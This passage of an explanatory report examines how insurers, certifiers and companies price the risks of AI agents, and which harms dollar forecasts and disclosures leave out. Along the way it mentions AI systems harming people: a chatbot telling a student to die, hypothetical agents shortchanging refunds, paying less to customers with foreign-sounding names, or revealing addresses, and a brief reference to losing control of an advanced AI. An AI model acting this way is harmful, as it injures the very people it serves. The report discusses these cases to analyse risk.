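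How well this works depends on how much of the loss the tester bears. Suppose a certifier earns a $20,000 fee for passing agent A, and the certificate leads insurers to charge $200,000 for a policy with expected claims of about $606,000, leaving an expected shortfall of about $406,000. A certifier that bears the whole shortfall has a strong reason to fail the agent, but one that bears less than about 5% of it expects to profit from passing the agent. ElevenLabs says its cover comes from other insurers and doesn't say what share of a claim, if any, AIUC would pay. Even a certifier that paid nothing would risk losing its insurance partners after a run of bad results, but that could take years.

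Paying claims also gives insurers more reason to get the average price right than to identify the safest agents. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall, even though individual customers are hard to price, because size, scale of use and sector predict losses well enough across many customers. Trout sees this as an advantage because even crude premiums rise with use and so discourage companies from taking on too much risk, but it also means an insurer can make money without a test that works. CSIS argues that cyber insurers learned to price risk without building the means to verify and control it. Trout is more optimistic, noting that these insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain security measures, such as multi-factor authentication.

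The argument is weakest for losses that the insurer won't pay. Under the policy with a $500,000 limit, the insurer expects to pay only $6,100 of the $20,000 expected annual loss from agent A's possible catastrophe. Preventing the catastrophe is worth less than a third as much to the insurer as to everyone affected, and nothing if the policy excludes it. The insurer also gains nothing by preventing losses that nobody notices or that victims can't claim for.

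Insurers that knowingly cover catastrophes have sometimes estimated their likelihood well. Trout reports that by the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The estimate in a government report of the time was one per 20,000. This precedent is encouraging, but a nuclear plant changes far less from year to year than an AI model does.

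Large AI developers may avoid outside insurers by setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive pays for its mistakes with the developer's money, so it provides no independent check. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers own jointly and that charges each according to its risk. No single company would control the board, and each would have a reason to question its rivals' test results because it would help pay for their accidents. But the developers would all want low premiums, and a mutual that set premiums too low might not find out until a catastrophe happened.

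## Harms that a dollar figure leaves out

An insurer pays for a loss only if the person harmed notices it, can show who caused it and asks for money. A forecast of claims can therefore be accurate and still omit much of the harm. A company that counts only its own costs can also miss much of the harm, and may even record some of it as a gain.

### How harm drops out of a forecast

Suppose five companies each pay 200,000 refunds a year through agents built on the same model, and a fault in the model makes every refund $0.50 too small. A million customers lose $500,000 in total. Complaining takes more than $0.50 worth of time, so perhaps one customer in 1,000 complains, and the companies repay $500 and keep the other $499,500. A single customer who lost $500,000 would probably sue. Lawyers can combine small claims in a class action, but only after someone notices that many refunds were too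 small.

Some losses are large enough to claim for but hard to prove. For example, an agent might offer smaller goodwill payments to customers with foreign-sounding names, but each customer sees only their own payment and can't compare it with others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* discounts such claims in its pricing method and suggests that policies cover a smaller share of them, up to a lower limit. Discounting makes sense for an insurer estimating what it will pay, but a company that used the same figure to decide where to add safeguards would do the least about the harms that are hardest for victims to prove.

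Other harms have no obvious price. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from November 2024 that involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google altered its search algorithms. The outlets could estimate their lost revenue, but the student's distress and the damage to press freedom have no equivalent dollar figure.

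Even when a harm has a price, that price may depend on the victim's income. Suppose an agent wrongly suspends two workers from a freelance platform for two weeks. One earns $600 a week and the other $3,000, so they lose $1,200 and $6,000. Suppose also that one suspension in 1,000 is a mistake, and that a $3 review of each suspension catches 80% of mistakes. Reviewing then saves money only when a mistake costs more than $3,750. A platform that compensates workers for lost earnings would save money by reviewing the better-paid worker's suspension but not the other's, although the lower-paid worker is more likely to miss a rent payment.

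A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a poorer company would forecast a smaller loss from the same catastrophe. Suppose the invented company has $2 million in assets and no insurance when agent A wipes its customer database. With the lognormal costs assumed earlier, the average cost is $1 million, but the company would bear only about $610,000 because it would go bankrupt in the most expensive cases. The other $390,000 would fall on customers and creditors.

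In all these cases, the company that could prevent the harm suffers little of it. Similarly, the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks in general, but developers, governments and other governance bodies most responsible for reducing them.

### Incidents rated for ten kinds of harm

Some incident records rate non-financial harms alongside financial ones. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each kind of harm from negligible to catastrophic for every incident in the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 of these incidents. Each incident had three ratings for each of ten kinds of harm, covering direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

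Direct financial harm got the lowest positive rating in 1,166 incidents (78%) and the highest in 10. The lowest rating includes incidents with no financial loss and, on the version of the scale published by MIT FutureTech, losses below $10,000. A database of direct financial losses above that amount would therefore leave out more than three-quarters of the incidents. Some of those were probably minor in every respect, and the paper doesn't report how many were serious in other ways.

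The table gives two measures from the paper. The severity score rises as more incidents get high ratings, and would be 0.25 if every incident were rated negligible. The concentration index measures how much the incidents cluster at the same severity level.

| Kind of harm | Severity score (direct harm) | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.499 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.525 |
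| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.537 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.542 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.554 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.600 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.626 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.643 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.656 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.658 |

Three kinds of harm that are rarely measured in dollars have higher direct severity scores than financial harm. Financial harm ranks first only in the inferred ratings, with a score of 0.368.

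The main contribution of the paper by Giudici and colleagues is a concentration index, which extends the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, to several quantities at once. It measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five severity levels, for direct, indirect and inferred harm together. A kind of harm scores high if nearly all its incidents are at one level, even the lowest, so a high score is easy to misread as a sign of severe harm.

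That is what happened with environmental harm. It scored 0.461 on a second index in the paper, where a harm whose incidents were all rated at one level would score 0.462. That level was negligible, since an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* contained only one incident with direct environmental damage rated any higher. In the table, ranking the harms by concentration exactly reverses their ranking by direct severity. Giudici and colleagues warn that concentration doesn't measure severity, but they suggest that the most concentrated harms may deserve closer attention. A company that followed this suggestion would start with the harms that the tracker rated least serious.

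The low environmental ratings may understate AI's environmental damage. MIT notes that its scale rates single incidents and so misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about global warming and the loss of critical thinking. No single event is large enough to report, so incident databases miss these harms, much as claims data miss the $0.50 refund errors.

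Li and colleagues also found that most of 499 incidents involving generative AI harmed people or organizations that weren't using the system, and who may therefore have no contract with the company responsible. Deliberate misuse, such as deepfake scams, was the most common cause, so the finding may not apply to a support agent's mistakes. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most of the harm fell on users.

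The severity ratings are rough. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two experts independently rated ten incidents with a kappa of 0.31, which it calls "fair" agreement. The language models agreed with the experts' final ratings about as well as the experts had agreed with each other. In Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a person's. These differences were more common for harms without a numerical threshold, which include many of the harms that a dollar figure omits.

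### Which risks companies tell investors about

A financial forecast should capture harms to other people if those harms eventually cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Allmendinger and colleagues tested a version of this idea using companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

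The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk. In half of these cases, it hadn't done so before the incident or in its next filing.

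| Incidents | Share whose risk type the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures | 33% |
| Social system harms | 98% |
| Harm to individuals or organizations | 41% |
| Harm to groups | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |

System failures include errors, false information and security flaws. Social system harms include disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information people rely on, and concentration of power. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a risk to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety and system failures, companies named only themselves as possible victims in the relevant passages.

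The researchers tested whether the gap arose only because companies disclose more about common risks. They randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms, compared with the 54% and 29% expected by chance.

Disclosure has improved much more for some harms than for others. Before 2024, companies never disclosed the risk type in 85% of incidents in which discrimination or toxic content harmed a group or society, but the figure has since fallen to 3%. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. Victims of discrimination can complain or sue, but no individual has a clear claim for damage to public debate.

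That explanation fits the results, but the study measured what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them. Some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive for the company, while others may have been serious for the victim but too small to matter to investors in a large firm. Amazon, for instance, had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in only 8 of 150 incidents. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The result also depends on how closely a disclosed risk must match the incident. If any mention of AI harm in a filing counted as a match, the share of undisclosed incidents would fall from 50% to 26%.

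### Giving life and injury a price

One remedy is to put a price on harms that don't have one. Governments already do this for deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation uses a "value of a statistical life" of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not on the price of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

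Suppose a company's support agent answers questions about a medical device, and one task in 10 million leads to a death. At 200,000 tasks a year, the company should expect 0.02 deaths a year. If it would settle each case for $1 million, its forecast includes $20,000 a year for deaths. At the official value of $14.2 million per death, the forecast would include $284,000, which could justify a much more expensive safeguard. Using the same value for everyone also avoids treating a poorer person's death as a smaller loss.

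The value still depends on contested choices. The US Department of Transportation initially set it at $2.5 million in 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008), and used $9.1 million for 2012. Inflation and rising incomes explain only part of the increase. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, then withdrew that guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had seen "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach. The withdrawal halved the calculated benefit of preventing a child's death.

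A memo that Ford sent to US regulators in 1973 is the best-known warning about such calculations. Ford compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks in rollover crashes, about $137 million, with the benefit of avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The benefit came to $49.5 million, so the safety measure didn't appear worthwhile. The memo became notorious during lawsuits over fires in the Ford Pinto, although it covered vehicles across the industry and used the regulator's value for a death.

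The result would have reversed if Ford had valued each death at more than about $690,000. The government's 1993 value was higher than that, at roughly $770,000 in 1973 dollars. Ford's arithmetic was right, but it used a value that the government later considered far too low. An AI company that uses its usual settlement payment as the cost of a death could make the same mistake.

Privacy and fair treatment have no comparable standard value, but laws can make violations expensive. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. A company can add expected fines to its forecast, but expected fines depend on the chance of being caught as well as the harm. If regulators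 catch one violation in ten, the expected fine matches the harm only if each fine is ten times the harm.

### Reporting each harm separately

A company can instead report several figures, each in its own unit. MIT FutureTech's published scale does this for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
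| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000–$1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

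The same level doesn't represent the same amount of harm in every category, as Mylius, who developed an earlier version of the scale, says. If it did, a million deaths would be about as bad as losing $100 billion. That is $100,000 per death, while the official US value is $14.2 million. A company therefore shouldn't add or average the levels. The financial column also has a gap, since a $50 billion loss is too large to be severe and too small to be catastrophic.

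People may not consider every harm on a list. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this scale to give each risk one overall rating, based on its most serious kind of harm. According to the study, they may have concentrated on financial loss because it was easy to quantify. Any list also omits some harms. MIT has since added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation to its tracker, and the experts' scale did not directly cover harm to animals.

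For the invented company, a short report would be more practical than ten ratings. Suppose that 100 of agent A's 4,000 minor errors a year reveal a customer's address to a stranger, compared with 2,200 of agent B's 8,000. Each costs the company $40, like any other minor error. If A's serious errors all resemble the deleted record, the report would look like this:

| Expected result per year | Agent A | Agent B |
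|---|---|---|
| Company's loss | $1,160,000 | $320,000 |
| Customers' uncompensated financial loss | $1,100,000 | $0 |
| People whose address a stranger sees | 100 | 2,200 |

Judged by the first row alone, B is clearly better. The second row also favors B, but the third counts against it, and the table doesn't show how much a revealed address matters. A few of those customers might be hiding from a violent former partner, so even counting the people affected would treat very different harms as equal.

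The case for using dollars is strongest here. Choosing B saves the company and its customers a combined $1.94 million and reveals 2,100 more addresses. Anyone who chooses B on these figures accepts each additional disclosure in exchange for about $920 in savings. If the third row stays in its own units, the company still makes that trade-off but doesn't have to state a price. Once someone writes down $920, a customer or regulator can object that it's too low. A manager with a fixed budget may also ignore a harm that has no dollar figure.

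The company could address both concerns by reporting the separate results first and then calculating the price per revealed address at which its decision would change, which is $920 here. It would then only have to decide whether revealing an address is clearly better or worse than losing $920, without claiming that an address is worth that amount. This works less well when one option is better on some non-financial harms and worse on others, because each harm then needs a price or a ranking.

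Requiring companies to publish such figures would also help people outside the company. Allmendinger and colleagues favour "double materiality", a rule under which companies report risks to the people they affect as well as to investors. European sustainability reporting already uses it, but none of its ten topics specifically covers AI. There is some evidence that disclosure can change behaviour, since injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings.

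### Limits that savings cannot offset

The company may be unwilling to accept some harms for any amount of money. It can set a maximum rate for these harms and reject any agent that exceeds it, however much money the agent saves. The Princeton researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score for the same reason.

Suppose the company allows its agent to reveal at most 500 addresses a year, or one per 400 tasks. To be 95% confident that an agent meets this limit, the company could accept at most two such errors in a 3,000-task test. Agent A would pass about 81% of the time, while B would make around 33 errors and almost certainly fail. The company would then have to choose A despite its larger financial losses, fix B's privacy problem or use neither.

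Testing is much less useful for enforcing a limit on very rare harms, since confirming a limit of one death in 10 million tasks would take about 30 million tasks without a death. For harms this rare and serious, the company would do better to remove the permission that makes the harm possible. No test can confirm a limit of zero, and the only sure way to meet it may be not to use the agent.

Limits also work badly near the threshold. An agent expected to reveal 499 addresses passes and one expected to reveal 501 fails, although customers would hardly notice the difference. Once an agent passes, the limit gives the company no reason to reduce the number from 499 to 100. A company could therefore use a limit to exclude unacceptable agents, then count the remaining harm when it compares the rest. Choosing the limit is also a trade-off, because a stricter one may rule out an agent that helps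 many people. But the company makes that choice once and openly, before it knows which agent would be cheaper.

### Catastrophes beyond private insurance

Some possible losses are too large for any company or insurer to cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could, with difficulty, absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. They expect governments to provide most of the cover for larger losses, from risks such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, biological attacks or loss of control over an advanced AI system.

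The US Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in three layers, has been proposed as a model for covering AI catastrophes. Traditional insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If the same layers applied to a $100 billion AI catastrophe, the government would be responsible for about $86.5 billion. AI developers wouldn't pay for most of the damage, so they would have much less reason to prevent the worst outcomes than the total loss would justify.

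Trout and colleagues argue that the government already carries this risk, because it would have to respond to a disaster whether or not it had promised to. If it committed in advance, it could demand something in return, such as security measures, transparency or premiums. It could also run classified tests for dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could do, and give insurers summaries of the results. Experience with existing backstops is mixed. Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest net revenue, while Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism insurance programme created after the September 11 attacks as a subsidy and cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful.

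Catastrophe bonds could supply some additional money. Investors in these bonds earn a high return but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. Catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors would also need an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe before they could price a bond.

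Even a generous backstop may cover only part of the economic damage. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including lost economic output. Deaths accounted for $14 billion and property damage for $42 billion, so a forecast of those direct losses would have covered just over a third of the total. They attribute most of the rest to changes in spending and travel caused by fear, and part of it to insurers withdrawing cover. Money also can't restore a democracy or bring back the dead, and no institution could insure against human extinction.

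Courts could give companies a reason to prevent catastrophes whose damages nobody could pay. Trout and colleagues describe a proposal by their co-author Gabriel Weil, a law professor, to award larger punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. For example, if an accident had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the court might add $1 billion to the award. A company forecasting its losses would then count part of the damage beyond what its assets could cover. But the court would have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe, and large punitive awards could make the liability harder to insure.
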